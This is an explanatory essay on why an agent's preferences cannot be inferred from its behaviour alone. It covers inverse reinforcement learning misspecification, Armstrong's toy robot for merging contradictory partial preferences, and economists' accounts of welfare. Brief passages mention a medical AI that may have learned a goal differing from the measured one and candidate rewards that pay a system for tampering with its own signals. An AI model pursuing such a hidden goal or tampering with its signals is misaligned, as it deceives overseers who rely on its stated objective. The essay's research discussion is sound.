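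An algorithm that assumes perfect planning tolerates no misspecification, whether the goal is to identify the best policies or to rank all policies correctly. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann choice will identify the best policies as long as the agent has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best action in each situation. It will rank all policies correctly only if the agent follows Boltzmann choice, although the assumed β can be wrong.

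This explains why noise does less harm than bias. A noisy agent that usually does the right thing satisfies the condition on best policies. The tax agent violates it because its most likely action on days 1 and 2 is to wait, which is wrong. The hyperbolic agent also violates it when it takes the smaller, earlier reward.

Skalse and Abate also found that almost any natural choice model fails if the algorithm has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how actions change the environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a nearly correct value doesn't guarantee a nearly correct answer, though they had earlier supposed it would. The paper used a version of the STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1, where a reward function and its exact opposite are 1 apart. However small the error in the discount factor,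 the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be 0.5 or more.

The reason is that potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor for which someone designed it. Take the agent that walks from home to a corner and then to a café worth 10, and suppose its true discount factor is 0.91 but the algorithm assumes 0.9. The algorithm could infer a reward that adds 900 for reaching the corner and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. At 0.9 the two cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the addition has no effect on behaviour and the algorithm can't rule it out. At 0.91 the walk to the café is worth

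$$900 + 0.91 \times (10 - 1000) = -0.9$$

and staying at home is worth 0. A program that acted on this reward with the agent's real discount factor would never go to the café.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can lead an algorithm to infer the opposite of an agent's true preference. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, an agent whose utility for tea is 0.001 higher than for coffee picks tea 50.025% of the time, and an agent with the opposite preference picks it 49.975% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that, when an algorithm considers all reward functions, every choice model that varies smoothly with the reward has this problem, including Boltzmann choice.

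These theorems describe the worst case, which can involve rewards that few people would propose, such as 900 for reaching a street corner. Restricting the candidate reward functions can help. If the algorithm considers only those that reward a single step, for example, the wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best. But this restriction assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. The more encouraging results of Hong and colleagues also relied on restrictions, including one that Skalse and Abate criticise because nobody has shown how often it holds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead defines broader families of choice models, within which an algorithm can mistake one model for another without harm.

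### Looking inside the agent

Nesov's position suggests reading the agent's program. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Only one hand that Bob could hold would beat Alice's full house, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands.

When Alice calls in a card game against Bob, she may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Her code would distinguish them, because it would either estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half.

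These two versions of Alice would play differently in other hands, such as one where Bob looked nervous, so an observer could eventually tell them apart. But we can easily construct a pair that no observer could tell apart. Suppose another Alice wants Bob to win but has learned the strength of poker hands backwards, so whenever she is likely to win, she thinks Bob is. She will call and fold in exactly the same hands as the Alice who wants money.

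The code may not settle this case either. Both programs compute a number from the cards and call if the number is above a half. One programmer has named it "chance that I win" and the other "chance that Bob wins". If neither program uses the number for anything else, the programs differ only in that name. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading an agent's code works only if its variables mean what their names suggest; a brain has no named variables.

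A reader called Veedrac made a related objection. The simplicity argument deals with mathematical functions, for which reversing two signs is trivial. Veedrac argued that nobody had shown the same for physical people, and that a person competently pursuing good outcomes might be much simpler than one who pursues bad outcomes and reliably fails. Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that someone chooses for a purpose, not a fact about the agent. In his view, people interpret each other in similar ways because evolution gave them the same machinery for empathy, and an AI without that machinery could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they were fully rational.

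Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. Some things would still be hotter than others even if a scale gave hotter things lower numbers. Likewise, Veedrac argued, the fact that many reward functions are possible doesn't show that people have no real preferences. Armstrong accepted that people have preferences from their own point of view, but denied that a generic outside observer would attribute any particular set to them.

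The formal results don't prove Armstrong's view, which is close to Porter's. They show that behaviour doesn't determine the pair, which is compatible with Veedrac's belief that some further fact does. Veedrac's evidence for such a fact is that people have internal emotional states and attitudes. So even if Veedrac is right, an algorithm would have to examine more than behaviour.

### Varying the environment

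Watching the agent in other environments rules out some explanations of its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing a rational agent under all possible dynamics can determine its reward up to differences that don't matter. New environments can help even when the agent is biased, as when offering the procrastinator a binding appointment showed that the algorithm had wrongly inferred a liking for delay. They also count against an explanation that only lists what the agent has done so far, because such a list doesn't predict what the agent will do next. But they can never distinguish a pair from its reversal, because both predict the same action in every environment.

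*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much can remain uncertain even when the observer knows the agent's goal and knows that it plans perfectly. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned how well each works for its current patients. The observer wants to predict which it will choose for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

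Suppose 40% of the current patients have that blood pressure naturally. Treatment 1 works for all of them, and treatment 0 works for half. The data don't show what the AI expects for the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure. If it expects treatment 0 to work for all of them and treatment 1 for none, it will rate treatment 0 at 0.8 and treatment 1 at 0.4. If it expects the reverse, it will rate them at 0.2 and 1. The observer therefore can't rule out either choice.

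It would help if the drug's effect were less unusual. If 90% of the current patients had that blood pressure and the treatments worked equally well for them, treatment 1 would be better by at least 0.35 whatever the AI believed about the rest. Observing the AI in several environments can also narrow the range. But if the observer knows only that something about the environment will change, the observer can't rule out any choice.

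All of this assumes the observer knows the AI's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a goal of its own, which may differ from the measured one. Unless the observer assumes some relationship between the two goals, the AI's behaviour does not rule out any treatment as the one it would prefer.

### Tests without an attainable answer

An algorithm that returns every reward function compatible with the agent's behaviour, rather than choosing one, still needs a normative assumption. Without a limit on how far the agent falls short of optimal, or some other assumption about the planner, all reward functions would be compatible.

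This affects what a benchmark can measure. Suppose one contains both the Alice who wants money and the Alice who wants Bob to win but has learned the ranking of hands backwards. The experimenter wrote both, so their preferences are known. But an algorithm given only their play has no basis for telling them apart, and if it must give a single answer for each, it can't average more than 50%. If the benchmark contained only the first Alice, an algorithm that assumed poker players want money would score 100%. That score would show that the algorithm's assumption matched the experimenter's, but it would be no evidence that the algorithm had inferred Alice's preference from her play.

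Experimenters can check for this before running a test. They can list the planners and rewards they consider plausible, work out which pairs would produce the same record, and calculate the best score any algorithm could get. If the six chocolate bidders are equally common, for example, no algorithm can identify the right explanation more than one time in six on average. An algorithm can still get the preferred chocolate right four times in six by always answering "dark". If the experimenter also tells an algorithm that the auctioneer's words have no effect, only the first two bidders remain possible. The algorithm can then identify the preferred chocolate every time, though it still can't determine whether the number caused a bias or gave the bidder pleasure.

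## How can contradictory preferences be combined into one utility function?

To get around the result he proved with Mindermann, Armstrong looks inside the agent for the comparisons it makes when it imagines a situation, and assumes that those comparisons, suitably merged, are its preferences. This is another normative assumption, so watching the agent can't confirm it. Merging the comparisons is also a practical problem, because they may contradict each other or leave gaps.

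In *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), Armstrong works through how to merge the contradictory preferences of an imaginary robot that stands in for a person. He would have preferred to use an existing machine-learning agent but couldn't find one transparent enough. Nobody built the robot or ran an algorithm on it, so the example shows what the method would return but doesn't test how well it performs.

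### What the robot prefers

The robot spends 1,000 time steps sorting rubes (red cubes) and bleggs (blue eggs). They arrive on a conveyor belt that moves one square to the right each step and eventually carries them out of the room for good. The room has four bins, and at first the robot cares about only two of them, one for each kind of object.

Armstrong calls the robot's comparisons partial preferences. Each one compares two imagined situations that differ in a single respect, such as the location of one rube. An experimenter elicits them with one-step hypotheticals, which are brief descriptions that lead the agent to imagine a situation and form a preference. The robot's answers vary with the wording of the question, so each partial preference has an average weight, which measures its strength, and a standard deviation.

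| Partial preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | 0 |
| Staying put on the belt over moving one square right | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows contradict each other. For rubes, the robot prefers the right bin to the floor by 12 and the floor to the wrong bin by 12, so it should prefer the right bin to the wrong one by 24, but that preference has a weight of 20. The robot also has no preference between a blegg on the floor and a blegg on the belt. It cares less about bleggs than rubes, so Armstrong subtracts 3 from each of the first four rube weights to get the blegg weights. The fourth would become −1, but weights can't be negative, so he sets it to 0.

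It also has a preference between any two floor tiles, with a weight of only 0.001, and the specification allows these preferences to be circular. Armstrong assumes that machine learning would identify these preferences and the effects of wording as unimportant. He acknowledges that a real learning agent would improve the example most at this step.

Some questions need more than one comparison. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic if there is a 10% chance that all of them will die. A person has to reason about that in stages. Similarly, when an experimenter asks the robot to compare a rube in its bin with a rube on the belt, it compares the bin with the floor, then the floor with the belt.

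### The merging formula

Armstrong first tried turning each partial preference into a small utility function and adding these together. *Toy model piece #5* (2019) explains why he gave this up. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E, all with a weight of 1. A and B then get the same total utility, even though the agent prefers A to B, because B also gains from being preferred to D and E. If the agent also preferred B to a sixth option, B would get a higher utility than A. The Borda count has a similar fault because it also rewards an option for the number of others it beats.

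His replacement treats each weight as a target for the gap between two utilities. If preference i has weight wᵢ and ranks H above G, then U(H) − U(G) should be close to wᵢ. The merged utility function is the one that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i \times \text{average of } \big(w_i - (U(H) - U(G))\big)^2$$

where the average runs over all the pairs that preference i covers. For the five preferences above, it puts A two-thirds above B, C two-thirds below B, and D and E a full 1 below B.

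A smaller example, not taken from Armstrong, shows how the formula handles a contradiction. Suppose A is preferred to B by 2 and B to C by 2, but A is preferred to C by only 1.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated strength | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary least squares (A = 2, B = 1, C = 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Armstrong's formula (A = 2.5, B = 1.25, C = 0) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of the squared errors, and its utilities differ from each stated strength by 1. Armstrong's formula also multiplies each squared error by the preference's weight, so its utilities are closer to the two stronger preferences and further from the weak one. The two methods agree when all the weights are equal. Here Armstrong's utilities are 1.25 times the least-squares ones, so both sets describe the same preferences among A, B and C, including preferences over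 gambles. The difference would matter only if another option were added.

Armstrong uses the weight twice because he thinks that people who only slightly prefer H to G also don't much mind if the ranking comes out wrong. He accepts that this might not hold for other agents. If an agent had only a slight preference but cared strongly about having it ranked correctly, the method would have to record two numbers instead of one.

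For rubes, set the utility of the floor to 0, the right bin to x and the wrong bin to −x. The formula then minimises

$$20\,(20 - 2x)^2 + 12\,(12 - x)^2 + 12\,(12 - x)^2$$

which gives x = (20² + 12²)/(2 × 20 + 12), or 10.46. The same calculation for bleggs gives 8.60. So moving a rube from the floor to its bin is worth 10.46 and moving a blegg is worth 8.60. The gap between the two bins for a rube is 20.92, which lies between the 20 that the robot stated and the 24 that its other answers imply.

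The stamp collector's three preferences are equally strong, so the formula gives all the stamps equal utility, as the Boltzmann fit did. It would rank some stamps above others only if the preferences differed in strength.

An experimenter can check this arithmetic but can't score the result the way one scores an estimate of the tea drinker's utility gap, because Armstrong specified the robot's partial preferences but no overall utility function behind them. He also gave no rule for how the robot acts, so there is no behaviour to predict. In his view, merging constructs a utility function that didn't exist before, and the process could reasonably have produced a different one.

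### The odd values on the conveyor belt

For rubes, the two belt preferences combine into a penalty of 4.44 when a rube leaves the room. The values for bleggs are stranger.

| Position of the blegg | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Out of the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Armstrong thinks common sense suggests | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| What the method returns | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

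The differences between squares are right, but every value in the row is 2 too high. The floor is worth 0, so under these values a blegg is better off on the first square of the belt than on the floor, a preference the robot never stated. If time were about to run out and no bin was within reach, a program acting on these values would put a blegg back on the belt.

The cause is the missing preference between belt and floor. The formula can only determine the utility gap between two outcomes if a chain of preferences connects them, and no chain connects a blegg on the belt with a blegg anywhere else. In such cases, Armstrong gives each unconnected group of outcomes the same average utility by default. A reader of *Toy model piece #5* asked why the averages should be equal, and the reply was that nobody yet has any information that distinguishes the groups.

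That is a reasonable answer if the program must return a single utility function, but irrelevant facts can affect the result. With nine squares on the belt instead of four, the values would run from 4.5 down to −4.5, and the penalty for losing a blegg would be 4.5 instead of 2. A partial ordering would avoid the problem by leaving belt and floor unranked for bleggs.

Armstrong points out that the damage is limited in practice. While an object is still in the room, the robot can lift it off the belt, so for most of the 1,000 steps only the penalty for leaving matters.

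### Meta-preferences

The robot also has two meta-preferences. The first, with weight 1, is that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other. The second, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should count. In Armstrong's method, a meta-preference changes the weights of ordinary preferences, and the formula then runs again on the new weights.

The preference for symmetry moves each weight by 1 towards its counterpart, so the 20 for rubes falls to 19 and the 17 for bleggs rises to 18. If the symmetry preference had a weight of 1.5, the two would be equal.

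The preference for bins has a weight of only 2, but it removes the belt values altogether, even the one of −4.44, because it reduces the weights of the two belt preferences from 2 and 1 to zero. The robot therefore rejects the values that Armstrong found ugly, but only because he gave it a suitable meta-preference, and a robot without one could not reject them.

He then considers a preference about how preferences are merged. The formula so far doesn't account for how much the robot's answers varied with wording, and the robot might want less consistent preferences to count for less. One way is to subtract each preference's standard deviation from its weight. The table shows the three right-bin and wrong-bin weights at each stage, in the same order as before, and the utility of moving one object from the floor to its bin.

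| Stage | Rube weights | Blegg weights | One rube | One blegg | Five rubes or six bleggs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 20, 12, 12 | 17, 9, 9 | 10.46 | 8.60 | Rubes (52.3 to 51.6) |
| After symmetry | 19, 11, 11 | 18, 10, 10 | 9.84 | 9.22 | Bleggs (55.3 to 49.2) |
| After subtracting deviations | 18, 9, 9 | 17, 8, 8 | 9.00 | 8.40 | Bleggs (50.4 to 45.0) |

The last column is for the case where the robot has time to put away either five rubes or six bleggs from the floor. The preference for symmetry reverses the choice, but the choice is hardly affected by the preference about merging, which lowers both utilities by similar proportions.

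Armstrong mixes the utility functions in the second and third rows instead of replacing the old one with the new one. The new function, in the third row, gets the weight of the robot's preference about merging, and the old one gets a "default weight", d, that belongs to the standard method. If d is large, the robot's view of how to merge its preferences makes almost no difference. Nothing in the robot determines d, so the algorithm's designer has to choose it.

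The designer also has to decide how much weight to give meta-preferences. Unlike the robot example, *Learning (meta-)preferences* assumes that higher-order preferences override all lower ones, so even a weak wish for symmetry would make a rube and a blegg exactly equal in value. It acknowledges that some weighting might be better, since a wish to stop procrastinating is good only if it doesn't suppress too much imagination, but says it isn't clear how that would work.

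### Preferences that change during the task

Next, Armstrong adds a second robot doing the same job. Before they start, the first robot says that it doesn't matter which of them puts an object away. Its utility is then the sum of the two robots' scores, S + T, where S is its own. Halfway through, its answers are different. It now wants to have achieved at least as much as the other robot, and cares who does the work until it has caught up. Armstrong represents this as a smoothed version of

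$$\min(2S,\; S + T)$$

If S is 30 and T is 50, the minimum is 60. Another 10 for the first robot would raise it to 80, while another 10 for the second would leave it at 60. If the first robot were ahead, 60 to 50, another 10 for either robot would raise the minimum from 110 to 120.

The algorithm has to decide whether to treat the robot's earlier or later answers as its preferences, the same problem that Wei Dai's number theorist posed. Armstrong says the method needs another default if the robot has no view on which to use. But the robot may have a strong meta-preference for following its expected future answers, while wrongly believing that they will match its present ones. If the algorithm can predict the later answers, it can correct this mistake and use them, which follows the robot's meta-preference even though the robot wouldn't have predicted the result.

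This settles the question for the robot because Armstrong wrote the rule into it, but Dai specified no such rule for his agent. Someone could also object that the robot's calmer, earlier answer was better because the wish to keep up with a rival is a passing weakness.

### Purple objects

After a while, purple cubes and purple eggs start to arrive. The robot's preferences cover only red cubes and blue eggs, and Armstrong sees three obvious ways to extend them:

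- **Ignore the purple objects.** This requires a sharp boundary somewhere between a slightly purple rube and a slightly red purple cube.
- **Treat them as partial rubes and bleggs.** If a purple cube counts as half a rube, putting it in the rube bin earns half the reward.
- **Use the two spare bins.** The four bins become a scale from rube to blegg, with purple cubes in the second bin and purple eggs in the third.

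All three extensions give the same results for ordinary rubes and bleggs, so the robot's earlier answers don't show which one to use. Its two meta-preferences don't either, because each extension involves only the bins and can treat the two kinds of object alike. Armstrong says the choice will depend on how the machine-learning process extends concepts, on the designer's defaults, or on further meta-preferences.

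A purple icosahedron is even harder to classify. Its colour is halfway between red and blue, and it is roundish but has flat faces. Armstrong supposes that this robot associates rubes most strongly with their colour and next with their sharp edges, so it treats the icosahedron as more like a rube. A robot with different associations would put it with the bleggs.

Finally, he imagines objects that resemble neither kind, some of them alive or floating in the air, and a button that stops them from coming. If only the bins matter, the button is worthless, since the robot can simply ignore the objects. If the belt values still apply, a cautious robot might press it, because an object might count as partly a rube, and letting it leave the room would then be a loss. For an object that is half rube and half blegg, Armstrong's formula puts the value of pressing the button at up to 3.22. With the blegg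 penalty that common sense suggested, 4 instead of 2, that figure would be 4.22, so the arbitrary default about averages affects a decision about objects the robot has never seen.

Armstrong's later work on what he calls concept extrapolation would change this procedure. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on a podcast about AI safety, he describes a system trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The expression and the text always matched, so nothing in training required the system to distinguish them. When it encounters pictures in which they differ, it should generate several candidate rewards, such as one for smiles and one for the word "happy", instead of continuing with whichever it learned.

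For the sorting robot, colour and shape always went together until the purple objects arrived. An algorithm using this approach would return "sort by colour" and "sort by shape" as separate candidates. It would also use the new objects to decide which candidates are worth considering, since red eggs would separate colour from shape in a way that purple cubes don't. Someone still has to choose among the candidates. Armstrong mentions asking people, preferring the simplest candidate, and ruling out those that reward the system for tampering with its own signals. He also leaves open whether to extend the ordinary preferences first and then fit them to the meta-preferences, or the other way round, and thinks this is mostly a question for experiment.

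### Where do the partial preferences come from?

The robot starts with a clear list of weights. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* (2019), Charlie Steiner doubted that an algorithm could get such a list from a person. He wrote before the robot example appeared and was addressing the general research programme it illustrates.

A partial preference consists of a comparison and the mental model in which the person made it. Steiner asked whether extracting that model would require the AI to interpret people as having beliefs and desires, as flexibly as people interpret each other. If so, most of the difficulty of learning preferences lies in a step that the robot example takes as given. Armstrong also assumes that the robot's terms, such as "rube" and "floor", already refer to the right things, and Steiner thought that translating a person's concepts into an AI's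 would need the same skill in interpretation.

He also argued that an AI trained only to predict people won't necessarily develop that skill. It might predict best by modelling people in much finer detail than they themselves use, and its model might then contain nothing that corresponds to "healthy" or "fair". Someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, but an AI that had learned the preference as a description of particular organs would prevent it.

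One commenter replied that this is the ordinary problem of generalising from examples, which machine learning will have to solve anyway before AI becomes very capable. The commenter suggested that the system find every reasonable generalisation, invent cases on which they disagree, and ask people about those. The robot, for example, would be shown a purple cube and asked where it belongs. Steiner answered that the examples don't determine which generalisation is right, so that information has to come from people, and that people give contradictory and poorly considered answers about unfamiliar cases. The suggestion works well if the robot already has a stable answer about purple cubes, but less well if it makes up an answer on the spot that depends on the wording.

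A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* noted that people find it hard to use a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and that they may not know they are doing it badly. A method that treats their stated weights as accurate will build this error into the utility function. The commenter wanted a model of the person that could learn about such errors from evidence other than the person's answers. That would again require a choice model, this time of how people answer questions about preference strength.

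Steiner's broadest complaint was that the programme consists mainly of hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing features that made sense to them, but larger models with more computing power and few such features later did better. He thought value learning might go the same way, although he liked Armstrong's outline more than most proposals. The robot's belt values give his view some support, since a rule that looked harmless in general produced a preference that nobody held. But a large learned model would also have to rank bleggs on the belt relative to bleggs on the floor, and its designers might find that ranking much harder to explain.

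Steiner also distrusted using meta-preferences. People often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if an AI carried them out, so each extra layer made him trust the result less. Armstrong told another commenter with a similar concern that he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences where their meta-preferences seem terrible. The algorithm would then need a way to recognise terrible meta-preferences, and it couldn't simply rely on the judgment of the people who hold them.

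## Which account of preference should the test agent be judged by?

Armstrong's merging formula depends on one view of what an agent's preferences are. Economists and philosophers have defended several others, which can lead to different conclusions even about a very simple agent, such as one that chooses among three summer holidays, a, b and c. In the morning it ranks a over b over c, and in the evening b over a over c. It makes 70% of its choices in the morning. The holidays are the same whenever it books, so the time of day affects only its choice. The agent has no meta-preference, and its specification doesn't mark either ranking as a mistake.

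| Account | Answer for this agent | What the account has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A consistent preference distorted by error | Either the morning ranking or the evening one | Which time of day produces the errors |
| Only what choices never contradict | a and b both over c, with a and b unranked | Both kinds of choice count, and the time of day isn't part of the option |
| A model of how context affects choice | Depends on the model | The model is right |
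| A weighted average over contexts | a first by frequency, but possibly b first if strengths count | The weights are right, and strengths are comparable across contexts |
| What the agent would want if better informed | Possibly any order, even c first | Someone can correct its beliefs without altering its desires |
| Preferences constructed when someone asks | No ranking of a and b outside a context | The agent stores no ranking that its answers express |

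### A true ranking distorted by error

Economists call the first approach preference purification. They treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. The approach works best when there is independent evidence of a mistake. If the agent adds up prices wrongly in the evening and ranks b first only because of the wrong total, almost everyone would agree that it prefers a.

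Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Removing the shell's distortions would then reveal the inner agent's consistent preferences. But the holiday agent may have no such preferences. In the morning it might think mostly about rest, which favours a, and in the evening mostly about adventure, which favours b. It could reason without error both times and still reach different answers, so what it would choose if it reasoned correctly doesn't determine a single ranking.

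The critique makes three objections: purified preferences have no basis in psychology, economists have little evidence of what those preferences are, and policy should help people choose instead of trying to satisfy their purified preferences. An experimenter can answer the first two for a test agent by writing an inner rational agent into its code. Lee and colleagues built their mistaken teacher this way. Its code finds the better clip and then sometimes reports the other one. The third objection would still apply, because it concerns how to treat people even when their purified preferences are known.

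Thoma (2020), discussing a book in which Sugden developed the critique, considers the critique a powerful objection to what many recent proposals in welfare economics share. In *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist could then look for a coherent version of someone's preferences without claiming that it was hidden inside them. This avoids the implausible psychology, but coherence alone can't determine which of the holiday agent's two rankings to keep, because each is coherent.

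### What the agent's choices never contradict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare by choices, without reference to hidden preferences. They rank x above y if the agent never chooses y when x is available, whatever the context. The holiday agent never chooses c when it could have a or b, so both rank above c. It sometimes chooses a over b and sometimes b over a, so those two remain unranked. The result would be the same if the agent made 99% of its choices in the morning instead of 70%.

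Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ordering never contains a cycle if the economist knows what the agent would choose from every finite set of options. This condition matters for the stamp collector, whose choices between pairs form a cycle. If she takes A when a dealer offers all three stamps, A ranks above B and B above C. A and C are unranked, because she takes C from that pair but A from the three. The ordering has no cycle, and A is the best of the three.

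They also prove that any other ordering that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs than theirs. For an agent like the holiday one, which maximises a utility function in each context, their ordering gives the same result as treating the agent's morning and evening selves as two people and ranking x above y only when both prefer x. Using the ordering doesn't require believing that the agent really contains two people.

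The economist still has to decide what counts as context. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition would stay the same if a planner chose on the agent's behalf. A red car is red whoever chooses it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which the agent chooses is part of the agent's act of choosing, so it belongs to the context. If the options were drinks to have immediately, a morning coffee and an evening coffee would be different experiences, so the agent's choices wouldn't conflict.

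The economist also has to decide which choices to count. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who chooses one thing in advance and another at the time. Some people would disregard the later choice as a lapse of self-control, while others would disregard the earlier one on the grounds that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Choices alone can't settle this, so Bernheim and Rangel prefer to include both and accept the ambiguity unless someone can justify excluding one.

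With this cautious approach, if the agent picked c over a on even one evening, the two would become unranked, and a Boltzmann agent picks everything occasionally. The economist could exclude such choices as mistakes, but would then need a theory of error, which the approach was meant to avoid. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends the approach because it doesn't need assumptions about people's objectives that may be unverifiable. That argument is strong when the agent is a person but weaker for a test agent, because the experimenter can check many of those assumptions in the code.

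### A model of how the context affects choice

Model-based welfare analysis interprets an agent's choices using a theory of its decision procedure. The approach is associated with Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant, who call the contexts "frames", and with Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti. Two procedures that would each produce exactly the holiday agent's choices show how much the interpretation can depend on the theory.

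- **An advertisement.** In the evening, the booking website advertises b, which moves b up one place in the agent's ranking. The morning ranking is undistorted, so the model gives a over b over c.
- **A good-enough rule.** The agent reads down a list and takes the first acceptable holiday. The list starts with a in the morning and b in the evening, and c is always last. The model shows that a and b are acceptable, but not which of them the agent prefers. It shows nothing about c, because the agent always stops before reaching it when a or b is available.

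Bernheim and Rangel's ordering is the same in both cases. This is the best argument for using a model, because someone who knows that the advertisement caused the reversal has relevant information that the choices don't contain. Bernheim and Rangel could use the same information to exclude choices made after seeing the advertisement, and the two approaches would then agree.

Test agents suit the model-based approach especially well because the experimenter wrote the agent's decision procedure and so knows that the model of it is right. But knowing how an advertisement changes a choice doesn't establish that it distorts the choice, since the advertisement might have told the agent about a lake it would love. The economist needs a further reason to treat the morning ranking as the real one.

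### Weighing mornings against evenings

If both rankings are genuine and someone has to book one holiday, averaging them is a natural solution. Counting each choice equally ranks *a* first, because the agent picks *a* over *b* 70% of the time. A Borda count also ranks *a* first, with scores of 0.85 for *a*, 0.65 for *b* and 0 for *c*, though it can reverse a majority preference in other cases.

The answer can change if the strength of each preference counts. The specification gives only rankings, so the experimenter would have to add utilities such as these.

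| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning (70%) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Evening (30%) | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | 2.7 | 4.4 | 0 |

Now b comes first. In general, b comes first if the evening gap between a and b is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the morning gap. The average is still meaningful only if the utilities share a scale, and choices made within a single context can't show whether they do.

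Weighting each ranking by how often the agent uses it is also questionable. If the agent took a new job and made only 40% of its choices in the morning, counting choices would put b first, even though neither ranking had changed. Anyone who decides when to ask the agent could change the result in the same way.

Bernheim and Rangel discuss an alternative by Green and Hojman that needs no weights. It explains inconsistent choices as compromises among rankings the agent holds at the same time, and counts one option as better only if all the rankings agree. This is closer to Dai's two-part agent than to an agent whose ranking depends on the time. One drawback is that its results don't generally match standard welfare analysis, even when the agent's choices are consistent.

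### What the agent would want if it knew more

If the hotel at a burned down last week and the agent hasn't heard, booking a because the agent always picks it in the morning would serve the agent poorly. Extrapolation can allow for the agent's ignorance. Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, is based on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. He applied it to humanity as a whole, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that the same reasoning can apply to one person.

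For the holiday agent, the answer depends on facts missing from the specification. If the agent ranks b first in the evening only because it wrongly believes that b is cheaper, correcting that belief would make it rank a first at all times. If neither ranking rests on a false belief, more information may not resolve the conflict. And if the agent doesn't know that c has the best beach, extrapolation could put c first, even though the agent has never chosen c over a or b.

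Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could obtain such answers from a person, because the ideal state is unattainable. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who proposed a similar standard, even required the ideal observer to be omniscient. An experimenter can edit a test agent's beliefs and rerun the agent, but only if its beliefs are separate from its desires.

Commenters on *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* disagreed about whether beliefs and desires are separate in people. Ricky Loynd had argued on another blog that they are not. Roko thought Loynd was half right, and that extrapolating a person works only to the extent that their beliefs and desires can be separated. His example was the creator of the Time Cube website, who insisted that each day is really four simultaneous days. Roko thought that little would remain of this man without his delusions, and that no single way of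 extrapolating him would be correct. But he expected that some people's beliefs and desires are separate enough that there is a fairly clear way to help them.

Roko also sketched a procedure for agents that have a distinct part that predicts the world. The procedure replaces that part's predictions with the truth, then looks at which outcomes the agent steers towards, compared with what would happen without the agent. Another commenter objected that, under one interpretation of probability, an agent's prior beliefs partly express how much it cares about different possible worlds, so replacing them with the truth could erase a preference.

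Vladimir Nesov thought that Roko was looking for the line between beliefs and desires in the wrong place. He suggested that a simple procedure might turn a complete description of a person into a wiser version of them, and the line would then be part of the procedure. By analogy, he said that asking for the yield strength of a whole car is the wrong question, but a simple method might still work on a detailed description of a complicated thing. He also warned Roko against using common sense to predict the output of a process that nobody yet had the concepts to specify. Roko called the point about procedures a good one, but suspected that the solution might resemble medicine, with many separate remedies and no unified theory.

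We can try both views on the holiday agent. If its code stores "b is cheaper" as a separate variable, Roko's procedure works. But perhaps the agent ranks b first in the evening because it believes that its ancestors' spirits live in the mountains there. Without that belief, it might have no reason to visit, or it might still want to go out of respect for its ancestors. If the code stores only one number for how strongly the mountains attract the agent, there is no belief to correct.

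Nesov could reply that a procedure may exist even though the agent has no belief variable. That is true, but he didn't supply a procedure, and two reasonable ones could treat the number differently. People would then have to choose between them, and the agent's code might not help.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Perhaps the agent has no opinion about a and b until someone asks, and then forms one from whatever comes to mind. Experiments by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec support a similar view of people. Anchoring changed what their subjects would pay, but the subjects' choices were otherwise consistent once that amount was set. The researchers saw this as a serious problem for the idea that choices reveal preferences. On this view, even perfectly consistent answers every morning would be poor evidence that the holiday agent has an underlying preference for a.

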